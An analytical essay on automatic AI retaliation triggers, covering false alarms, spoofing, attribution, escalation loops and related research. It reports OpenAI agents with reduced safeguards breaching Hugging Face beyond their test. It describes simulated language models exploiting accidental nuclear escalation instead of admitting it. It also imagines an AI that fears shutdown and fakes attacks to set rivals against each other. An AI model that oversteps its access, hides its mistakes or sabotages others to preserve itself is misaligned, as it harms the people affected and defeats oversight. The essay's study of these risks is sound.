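Aambø chooses the threshold with the largest gap between the probability of retaliating after a real attack and the probability of retaliating after a false one. This is usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule, although it is only half. Averaged over 13 imagined sets of voters, this threshold leads to retaliation after 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false ones. Aambø describes the inputs as stylised and the results as illustrative.

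A 12 per cent error rate would be disastrous for a real trigger. It applies each time the members judge a false attack, so if the alliance had voted on all 78 of NORAD's possible threats in 1979, it would have retaliated by mistake about nine times. Looking for the largest gap gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed retaliation and a percentage point of accidental retaliation, even though false alarms happen far more often than attacks and an accidental strike may start a war that nobody wanted.

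In the two-step game between A and B, a chance of retaliation of about 4.8 per cent is enough to deter B, which suggests a stricter rule. Aambø's model has a threshold of the same form. Requiring all four votes gives a 52 per cent chance of retaliation, more than ten times what A needs, and makes an accident over 2,000 times less likely than under the two-vote rule. A has no reason to accept the extra accidents to make retaliation more certain than deterrence requires.

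A may need a looser rule if its evidence is poor and B has a lot to gain. In one of Aambø's weaker cases, each member votes for retaliation after 60 per cent of real attacks and 20 per cent of false alarms. Requiring all four votes then gives only a 13 per cent chance of retaliation after a real attack. That would still deter the original B, but a B that stood to gain 50 would be deterred only by a chance of at least a third. To deter that B, A would have to accept three votes, which would raise the chance of retaliation to about 48 per cent and the chance of an accident from 0.16 to 2.7 per cent.

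All these figures assume that the voters make mistakes independently. Aambø admits this is highly unlikely, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. If the voters were four AI models that always agreed, the chance of accidental retaliation in the favourable case would return to 5 per cent, however many votes A required.

False alarms can also lead people to miss a real attack. Brown told Carter that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from leading officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of the false data.

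### What AI can improve, and why it is hard to test

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. AI could reduce both by making better use of the evidence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

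Such tools would probably have helped with some of the historical alarms. The moon took 20 minutes to move from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, so software that checked speed should have ruled out a missile. A fault detector might have detected the random 2s in the 1980 messages. The 1979 alarm would have been harder to catch, because the data came from a simulation that was supposed to look like an attack. In 1995 there was a real rocket, and the question was what it was for. Agahi argues more generally that AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation, which AI may lack.

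An AI model could learn from plenty of data on real missile launches. A Pentagon background note from 1980, published by the National Security Archive, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, most of which officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were heading in harmless directions. But no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the model would have to learn what one looks like from simulations, which reflect what their designers expect.

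Measuring a very low false-alarm rate would also take an impractically long time. If a system has run for n days without a false alarm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its daily rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and more than 800 years to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. They could collect the data faster by running a hundred copies at once, but if the copies ran in the same conditions, they would learn little about rare events that affect all of them. The earlier data might also no longer apply after a significant update.

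Engineers can simulate millions of days, but only with the hazards they think of. The designers of the Greenland radar seem not to have planned for radar echoes from the moon, and fixing that problem did not prevent the next one. GAO wrote that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". It expected NORAD's changes to prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 failures, but in 1985 it told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had not stopped.

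Tests can cause accidents too. The 1979 alarm came from test data, and the one on 6 June 1980 came while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault of three days earlier. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate site for developing and testing its software. A would similarly need to keep its tests separate from its live trigger, since a simulated attack that reached the trigger could start a real war.

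The shortage of data is less severe for A in one respect, because data centres fail often enough for engineers to learn a lot about ordinary failures. But the engineers would still have few or no examples of a rival destroying 30 per cent of the data centres within an hour, or of the rare accidents that could look like such an attack.

### How much accident risk is worth accepting?

According to the AI Incident Database, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". No system can meet that standard, so A's owner has to ask whether the device prevents more destruction than it causes. The answer depends on whose destruction the owner counts.

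Suppose that B has a 1 per cent chance of attacking A in any year, and that the device reduces this to 0.2 per cent. An attack destroys A. Without the device, A would not retaliate, as in the two-step game, so B would survive, but the device would destroy B too. If the device fires by accident, it destroys B, and B destroys A in return. Let a be the yearly chance of such an accident.

An owner that counts only its own destruction faces a yearly risk of 1 per cent without the device and 0.2 per cent plus *a* with it. The device is worth having if *a* is below 0.8 per cent.

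An outside observer who counts both sides equally gets a different answer. Without the device, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that one side is destroyed, so the expected loss is 0.01 sides a year. With it, every attack or accident destroys both sides, so the expected loss is 2 × (0.002 + a). The device is worth having only if a is below 0.003, or 0.3 per cent a year.

More generally, if the device reduces the yearly risk of attack from r to s, the owner accepts an accident risk of up to r − s, while the observer accepts only r/2 − s. So the observer would reject a device that cut the risk of attack by half or less, even if it never misfired. The table shows how the limits change if the device deters less well.

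| Yearly attack risk with the device | Accident risk the owner accepts | Accident risk the observer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Up to 0.8% | Up to 0.3% |
| 0.4% | Up to 0.6% | Up to 0.1% |
| 0.6% | Up to 0.4% | None |

Some of the model's other assumptions are also questionable. If people at A would sometimes have retaliated without the device, the observer's limit rises, because B was already at risk. If a war between A and B would harm bystanders as much as either side, and an attack on A alone would not harm them, that limit falls in the original case from 0.3 to about 0.13 per cent. The model also treats the deterrent effect as fixed, although a device that often misfires would give B less reason to hold back.

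The single sensor in the earlier example, with one false alarm in 10,000 days, would have about a 3.6 per cent chance of firing by mistake each year, which is above both the owner's and the observer's limits. Two fully independent sensors would reduce this to about 0.0004 per cent, which both would accept. If the two sensors have the shared fault described earlier, the risk is about 0.37 per cent a year, which is low enough for the owner to install the device but too high for the observer.

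Neither the owner nor the observer could confirm the figure by watching the device work. At 95 per cent confidence, showing that the risk was below the owner's limit would take about 375 years without an accident, and showing that it was below the observer's would take about 1,000 years. In practice, the owner would have to rely on its engineers' estimate of how often sensors that seem independent would fail together.

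## Could someone fake an attack to set off retaliation?

Engineers who estimate how often a trigger will misfire usually assume that nobody is trying to make it misfire. Two independent sensors might both fail by chance on only one day in 100 million, but someone who knows about both can try to fool them on the same day. If A's owner switches the trigger on only during a crisis, a forger can also wait for the crisis, when a real attack seems most likely.

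A trigger that outsiders understand gives them some control over A's weapons. Human leaders would be harder to use in this way, because a forger would have to guess what would convince them, and they might wait for more evidence. With a fixed rule, the forger only has to meet its conditions and can practise on a copy. A's weapons would do the damage, so the forger doesn't need weapons that could hurt B.

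Suppose a third AI system, C, competes with A and B for chips and electricity, or expects the owner of A or B to shut it down. C would gain if A and B crippled each other. It could try spoofing, which means faking the signs of an attack or of a particular attacker. It could also tamper with the trigger.

| What the intruder does | What A's mechanism does | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes an attack that never happened | Strikes B without cause | C, or leaders of A who want a pretext for war |
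| Attacks A and makes it look like B's work | Strikes B for what C did | C, which hurts both rivals and escapes blame |
| Corrupts the trigger | Strikes at the wrong time or the wrong target | C, or B if it can redirect the retaliation |
| Disables the trigger before a real attack | Does nothing | B |

### Faking, framing, corrupting and disabling

Faking an attack on A could be fairly easy. A's rule counts silent data centres, so C might only need to disrupt the network that carries their signals. Perimeter would have been much harder to fool, because a forger would have had to imitate a nuclear explosion and cut off communication with the Soviet leadership. B would rarely want to fake an attack, since A would retaliate against B. But B might do so if it could lure A into using its cyberweapons on a decoy, because B could then see which flaws they exploit and repair them.

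Framing someone else for a real attack is already common in cyberspace. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence, according to American officials, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. A victim can also blame the wrong party when nobody is trying to frame anyone. In 1998 the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq when it discovered intruders in its military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

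Corrupting the trigger means changing the rule, the sensor records or the list of targets. B might replace its own name on the list with C's. B might also lower the threshold so that an ordinary power cut sets off the retaliation, which would afterwards look like an accident. A can't easily remove this risk by redesigning the system. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make accidental use more likely. An intruder would need to break into only one computer if A kept its whole trigger there, but if A spread the trigger across many, its own engineers might no longer understand how the parts affect one another.

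Disabling the trigger helps B only if A doesn't find out and repair it, so B has to hide the advantage that might have persuaded A to back down. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that cyber operations against nuclear command systems create such incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A would stand firm because it trusted its deterrent, and B would attack because it believed the deterrent was broken. If B was wrong, both would suffer the retaliation.

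A could respond by making the trigger fire whenever someone tampers with it, so that B can't safely disable it. But then C could set off retaliation just by tampering with the trigger and letting A blame B, without having to fake an attack on hundreds of data centres.

### Deterrence when the attacker might be someone else

Baliga and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of deterrence in which the victim can't be sure who attacked. One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who did it. The defender then decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

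The signal can show an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to simulate one. Iranian engineers made the opposite mistake when they blamed faulty parts and incompetence for damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to their centrifuges.

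An attacker gains *x* by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It attacks if *x* exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party, but gets *y* − 1, which is a loss, if it hits an innocent one. So it retaliates against a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. In the two-step game, A did not want to retaliate even when it knew that B was guilty. The defender in this model is willing to retaliate if it knows who attacked, so Baliga and colleagues can study attribution separately.

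Suppose, for illustration, that there are two suspects, B and C, and that *y* is 0.25, so A retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. Each suspect's attacks look like its own work 80 per cent of the time and like the other's 20 per cent of the time. If B and C attack equally often, the chance that B carried out an attack that looks like its work is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent, so A retaliates.

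Now suppose C starts attacking four times as often. More of the attacks that look like B's are now C's, and the chance that B is responsible for one falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or 50 per cent. A is no longer sure enough to retaliate against B. B can exploit this by attacking almost three times as often as before, because A would be 75 per cent sure again only if B's attacks tripled.

The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, so they attack more too. A defender that concentrates on its most dangerous rival may therefore embolden the rivals it neglects, whose attacks then draw suspicion away from the dangerous one.

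A could stop B from hiding behind C by committing to strike B after every attack that looks like B's. But if C attacked four times as often as B, half of those strikes would punish B for C's attacks. If C also learned to copy B's methods, so that four out of five of its attacks looked like B's, that share would rise to 80 per cent. B would then have less reason to hold back, because A would keep striking it even if it did.

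### Better evidence can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues find that several improvements in A's ability to identify attackers always help A in their model. Reducing false alarms is one. Detecting attacks that A used to miss is another, provided that A identifies the newly detected attackers correctly or that detection has no effect on how well A identifies them. But A is better off missing an attack entirely than detecting it without enough evidence to retaliate against the culprit, because an attack of uncertain origin makes A less sure who carried out every other attack that looks similar.

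Two other improvements can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Any attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is Israeli with 76 per cent probability, so Iran retaliates in both cases. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. It is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Saudi to retaliate for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more often, which also makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

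The other is improving evidence that was already good enough to justify retaliation. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack that contains the code is certainly North Korean. But an apparent attack that comes from North Korean servers and lacks the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

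Both results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A could only gain by improving its sensors in secret. But A also needs to convince B that its trigger works, so it can't keep everything about its sensors secret.

### The best rule sometimes retaliates less

Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains from being able to commit in advance. A defender that decides after an attack considers only whether retaliating is worth the risk of hitting an innocent party. A defender that sets a rule beforehand can also consider the attacks the rule will prevent. In the model, every attacker attacks less often under the best such rule, or at least no more often.

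Under that rule, however, the defender does not retaliate more after every signal. In another of the paper's examples, a defender facing one possible attacker may see a weak or a strong sign of an attack. The weak sign appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack. The strong sign appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time when there was none.

| | Retaliation after weak sign | Retaliation after strong sign | Increase in chance of retaliation from attacking |
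|---|---|---|---|
| Decision after the signal | 50% | 50% | 1/6 |
| Best rule set in advance | 0% | 75% | 1/4 |

Retaliating after the weak sign does not deter attacks, because the attacker is equally likely to suffer retaliation whether or not it attacks. A defender that decides only after seeing the sign still retaliates sometimes, because it knows that the attacker takes every opportunity to attack and is therefore quite likely to be guilty. The best rule is to stop retaliating after the weak sign and retaliate more often after the strong one. This is just enough to deter the less determined of the example's two types of attacker, and with fewer attacks, the weak sign is even more likely to be a false alarm.

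System A's count of silent data centres might be a weak sign in this sense, in which case A would do better to ignore it unless other evidence pointed clearly to B. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a plain-language article by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, similarly warns against "swinging a big cudgel in response to every cyberattack". It says this would tempt other adversaries, risk hitting the wrong party and possibly lead to a catastrophic conflict. The model also suggests directing extra retaliation at the rivals most likely to be deterred, who are not always the most aggressive.

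In the model, attackers want to avoid retaliation against themselves but don't care whether the defender hits somebody else. This leaves out the most worrying version of C, which wants A and B to destroy each other and attacks so that A will retaliate against B. Some of the recommended improvements could even help this version of C. If A reduced its false alarms, it would have more confidence in each remaining alarm, including a forged one.

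Baliga and colleagues' model gives some idea of whom C would frame. Other things being equal, attackers in the model prefer to imitate a rival that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. Being easy to identify matters because evidence that points to such a rival is especially convincing. A reputation for aggression can also help the rival that has it. For example, China's reputation for hacking gives others a reason to attack through Chinese computers, which lets China deny attacks that it did carry out.

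### War games about broken command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a series of war games in which people faced an unreliable command system. In total, 580 people in 115 teams played the three-hour game, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford and institutions in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength had taken over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

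Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third group learned both facts, and the fourth learned neither.

Teams with a vulnerable command system did not strike early for fear of losing the ability to strike, although many scholars had expected them to. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of teams with only the cyberweapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of teams with both the cyberweapon and the vulnerability, but no team without the cyberweapon did. Teams with the cyberweapon were also more likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario. The rate was 41 per cent for teams with the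 cyberweapon alone and 38 per cent for those with both, compared with 28 per cent in each of the other groups.

This suggests that B may be most dangerous when it believes it can disable A's trigger. Confidence in the cyberweapon seems to have encouraged riskier plans, including attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Among players who had only the vulnerability, most said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48 per cent said so in the second.

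But vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without their command system. Many chose to give lower-level commanders authority to launch, or even to automate the decision, and some hoped this would deter the neighbour from using its cyberweapon. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders". Another told commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. Under that order, anyone who could break into the command system and pass as the neighbour might have been able to start a nuclear war, although human commanders could still have refused to launch.

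The games are better evidence that officials would be tempted to automate than of how often they would do it. Only 9 per cent of all the games in the second scenario included nuclear use, so the results for it come from few teams. Teams faced no live opponent who could react to their choices. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyberweapon more powerful than they thought likely in reality, to test whether even an extreme one would change behaviour.

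### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and for several days no outsider knew whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but that it did not know which model had powered the system. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

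OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

The intrusion would not have set off A's trigger, because the agents took data and passwords but did not shut down 30 per cent of anyone's data centres. But if Hugging Face had used a rule that retaliated against any serious intruder, the result would have depended on how the rule chose a target.

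If the rule had struck the computers the attack seemed to come from, it would have hit bystanders. Hugging Face saw the activity spread across many short-lived virtual machines and public services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents had taken control of an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and could launch further attacks from there. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Willison (2026), said the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

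A rule of retaliating against the likeliest suspect might have done no better. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker could have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions. The main culprit was a research model that OpenAI had never released and was testing with reduced safeguards, so few outsiders would have suspected it.

A rule requiring strong evidence would not have allowed retaliation before 20 July at the earliest, and then only because OpenAI had investigated itself and told the victim. A hostile rival would have had good reason to stay silent. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It learned a great deal about what the intruder had done but could not tell from this who the intruder was.

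Correctly identifying OpenAI's models as the attackers would still have been a poor reason to retaliate. OpenAI says that its models' actions were unintended and that the agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A threat of retaliation could have given OpenAI a reason to guard its agents more carefully, but the company could not have called off an attack it didn't know about. A trigger that only tests whether B's systems attacked would set off retaliation for this kind of accident as if it were deliberate.

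One case can't show how long attribution usually takes. A government with intelligence agencies might have found the answer sooner than Hugging Face did. But there is no sign that OpenAI's agents were trying to frame anyone, whereas if C wanted to start a war, it would leave evidence pointing to B. A's rule allows one hour to count the damage. If A also had to name the attacker within that hour, it would have far less evidence than Hugging Face had when it still didn't know who was responsible.

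## What happens when two automatic systems react to each other?

Two rivals with automatic triggers can start a war that neither of them wants, even if nobody fakes an attack. Suppose B installs the same software as A, so that each will attack the other's data centres if it loses 30 per cent of its own within an hour. Then, in a tense week, the following happens. (The numbers are illustrations.)

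1. A bad software update silences 12 per cent of A's data centres. This is too few to set off A's trigger, but as a precaution A moves copies of itself to rented computers abroad.
2. B detects the move. A system planning an attack would also hide copies of itself first, so B takes a precaution of its own and blocks all traffic from A's networks.
3. Some of A's data centres send their signals through cables that B controls. The block cuts off another 20 per cent, so A now counts 32 per cent as silent, and its software attacks B.
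4. The attack disables half of B's data centres. B's trigger fires, and B's software attacks A.

The first alarm was false, but the second was genuine because A had attacked B. Both systems worked as their designers intended. A's engineers could not have found the problem by testing A alone, because B's precaution caused more than half of the missing signals. Afterwards, each owner would have real damage to show and good reason to blame the other.

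Whether such precautions die out or build up depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its readiness by k steps for every step the other takes. If A takes one step, B takes k, A takes another k², and so on. If k is below 1, the two sides together take 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) steps. When k is 0.5, the total is two steps and the crisis settles down. When k is 0.9, the total is ten, which may be enough to set off one side's automatic retaliation. If k is 1 or more, readiness keeps rising until something stops it.

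A second device also adds a second source of accidents. In the earlier example, a device cut the yearly chance of an attack on A from 1 to 0.2 per cent, so A's owner would accept an accident risk of up to 0.8 per cent. Suppose B is in the same position, each side installs a device with an accident risk of 0.7 per cent, and an accident with either device would destroy both sides. A's yearly risk is then about 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.7, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when neither side had a device. But if A removes its device while B keeps one, A's risk rises to 1.7 per cent. Each owner therefore has a reason to keep its device, although both would be safer if neither had one.

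### Striking first to disable the trigger

If B fears that a human leader is about to attack by mistake, B can call and explain. A call can't stop an irrevocable trigger, so force may be B's only way to prevent a mistaken attack. B may then decide that attacking A's software is safer than waiting for it to misfire.

In the two-step game, B gains 5 from an attack that goes unpunished and loses 100 if A retaliates. Let m be the chance that A will strike B even if B does nothing, and let d be the chance that a first strike by B would disable A's retaliation. Waiting gives B −100m on average. Striking first gives it 5d − 100(1 − d), or 105d − 100. B does better by striking first if m is greater than 1 − 1.05d.

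| Chance that B's first strike disables A's retaliation | B does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an unprovoked attack is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 89.5% |
| 0% | No level of fear is enough |

The top row is dangerous because each side's fear of attack increases the other's. Suppose A and B could each disable the other's retaliation 90 per cent of the time. B thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that A's trigger will misfire, which is not quite enough to make B attack. If B also sees a 2 per cent chance that A will strike first out of fear of B, the total is about 6 per cent and B should attack. A can work this out too, so it has a much stronger reason to attack before B does. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

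A secure second strike, meaning retaliation that no first strike could prevent, removes the incentive to strike first. Suppose A spreads its retaliatory software over ten sites, and B has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. B would disable all ten only about 35 per cent of the time, so striking first would make sense only if B thought the chance of an unprovoked attack by A was above 63 per cent.

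This works only if a first strike wouldn't greatly reduce the damage that A could do. If B could always destroy enough of A's weapons to cut its own loss from 100 to 40, it would do better to strike whenever it thought the chance of an attack was above 40 per cent, even though A would certainly retaliate. A secure second strike leaves B with nothing to gain by attacking first, but it doesn't make A's trigger any less likely to misfire.

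The timing of A's precautions also matters. Dispersing copies of itself makes A's second strike more secure, but it is also what alarmed B in the example. If A does this in a calm period and leaves the copies in place, B has time to get used to the arrangement. If A waits for a crisis, B may think it has only hours before A's retaliation becomes impossible to disable.

### The flash crash of 2010

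Nobody has seen two automatic retaliation systems interact, but automatic trading programs have done something similar. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the American regulators of futures and share trading, describes how trades by some programs triggered more trades by others.

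Investors were already nervous about European debt. One large investor wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices, so it used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts that are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was designed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was a reasonable way to avoid swamping the market if high volume meant plenty of buyers.

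High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales. They then began to sell too, often to one another, which raised the volume. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the selling program responded to the higher volume by sending more sell orders. The program's target was 9 per cent of volume, and 9 per cent of eleven is about one, so its sales would grow if each contract it sold led to more than about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute. This is the same tipping point as k = 1 in the readiness example.

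The fall then spread to share prices because traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. According to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), high-frequency programs passed the same contracts back and forth like a "hot potato", and the price of E-Minis fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. By 2:45 p.m. the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

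At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, even though, as FOW reports, the selling program kept running until 2:51. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said its safeguards had "operated as designed", and slides the SEC (2010) presented that month also date the rebound from the pause. So the pause could stop the loop without switching off the program that had done most to start it. But it covered only one market, and a second crisis followed in individual shares. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

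The flash crash is good evidence that programs that each make sense alone can do great damage together, but much weaker evidence that a pause would stop A and B. The exchange could halt all E-Mini trading at once, and no trader could gain an advantage by ignoring the halt. No authority can halt both A's and B's software, and if A paused its own while B's kept running, A might lose its chance to retaliate. The traders also weren't trying to harm one another, so a pause gave them a chance to notice that prices had fallen too far. A pause between A and B might just give each side time to find more evidence of hostile preparations.

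Prices also fell in many small steps and could rise again. An automatic trigger may do nothing visible until its threshold is reached and then launch its whole attack. A safeguard would therefore have to stop the loop while both sides were still only taking precautions.

### Retaliation rules that allow for mistakes

Some retaliation is mild enough that both sides can recover. Game theorists study this case with repeated games, in which the same players play many rounds and can respond to earlier ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation represents peace and defection represents attack.

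Suppose A and B are at peace, but each side has a 1 per cent chance per round of wrongly seeing an attack. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. If both sides follow a rule of permanent retaliation, peace ends after an average of 1/0.0199, or about 50, rounds and never returns.

Now suppose that after an apparent attack both sides fight for five rounds and then return to peace, whatever happened during the fighting. They alternate between about 50 rounds of peace and five of fighting, so they are at peace for 50.25/55.25 of the time, or about 91 per cent.

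| Length of retaliation | Share of rounds at peace in the long run |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 0% |
| 5 rounds | 91% |
| 3 rounds | 94% |
| 1 round | 98% |

Shorter punishments preserve more peace but deter less. If B gains 5 points from a surprise attack and loses 2 in each round of fighting, one or two rounds of retaliation won't deter it, but three will. Three is therefore the best choice in this example, because more rounds would add suffering that isn't needed to deter B.

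The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this trade-off in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms in a cartel agree to limit production but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price may fall because a member is cheating or because demand has dropped. If it falls below a trigger price, all the firms start a price war by producing more for a fixed period, then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms know this but carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped.

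Tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, works badly when mistakes occur. Suppose A wrongly sees an attack and strikes B in the next round. B strikes back one round later, when A has already returned to peace, and the two keep taking turns attacking. With the same 1 per cent error rate, this lasts another 100 rounds on average, until the side due to stay peaceful sees an attack that did not happen. From then on, both sides attack in every round.

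*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod, 1995) compares ways to help tit for tat cope with errors. A generous version sometimes lets an attack go unpunished, while a contrite version accepts punishment for its own accidental attack without hitting back. Both did well, but the contrite version was better at restoring cooperation quickly once other players had also adapted to errors.

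But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, where the player knows that it meant to do something else. A false alarm is an error of perception. A would treat B as the first attacker, and so treat its own strike as justified and B's response as new aggression. Contrition only works if a player knows it has made a mistake, so it can't help here, but a generous rule still can because it doesn't depend on knowing who was wrong.

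All these results assume that both sides survive to play the next round. If A's first response destroys B, or makes B destroy A, peace lasts about 50 rounds on average whether A planned to punish B for one round or forever. Forgiveness can therefore help only if it comes before the first destructive response.

A could, for example, retaliate only if it detected an attack in two consecutive rounds. If both sides followed this rule and their errors in different rounds were independent, each would retaliate by mistake only about once in 10,000 rounds, and peace would last about 5,000 rounds on average instead of 50. The drawback is that A would have to withstand the first round of a real attack and still be able to retaliate after the second, which again requires a secure second strike. Alternatively, A could limit its first response to something reversible, such as cutting B off from a shared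 network for an hour. Both sides could then recover from a mistake, but the threat might not deter a rival with a lot to gain.

### Crisis simulations with language models

The trading programs and the players in these games follow fixed rules. A or B might instead ask an AI model what to do when the other side seems to be preparing for war. In an early study of this, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models played the leaders of invented nations in wargames. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

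In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

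In Payne's simulation, whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which replaced the action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, mostly because of the rates Payne chose and the large number of nuclear-level actions.

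At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, with three instances. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. In one of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text repeatedly attributes both cases to accidents.)

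The models could have used their public statements to explain that an escalation was accidental, but Payne quotes several that planned to exploit the accident instead. GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident might convince its opponent that it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure territory. This is the opposite of Wu and Axelrod's contrite strategy. It also suggests that an AI system might not admit a mistake even after identifying it.

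Threats rarely led to de-escalation. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing.

The game's rules probably explain part of this. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. A model that made concessions would have given up the only thing the game rewarded. Payne also told the models that they led states resembling the Cold War superpowers, one of them under an unpredictable leader with a high tolerance for risk.

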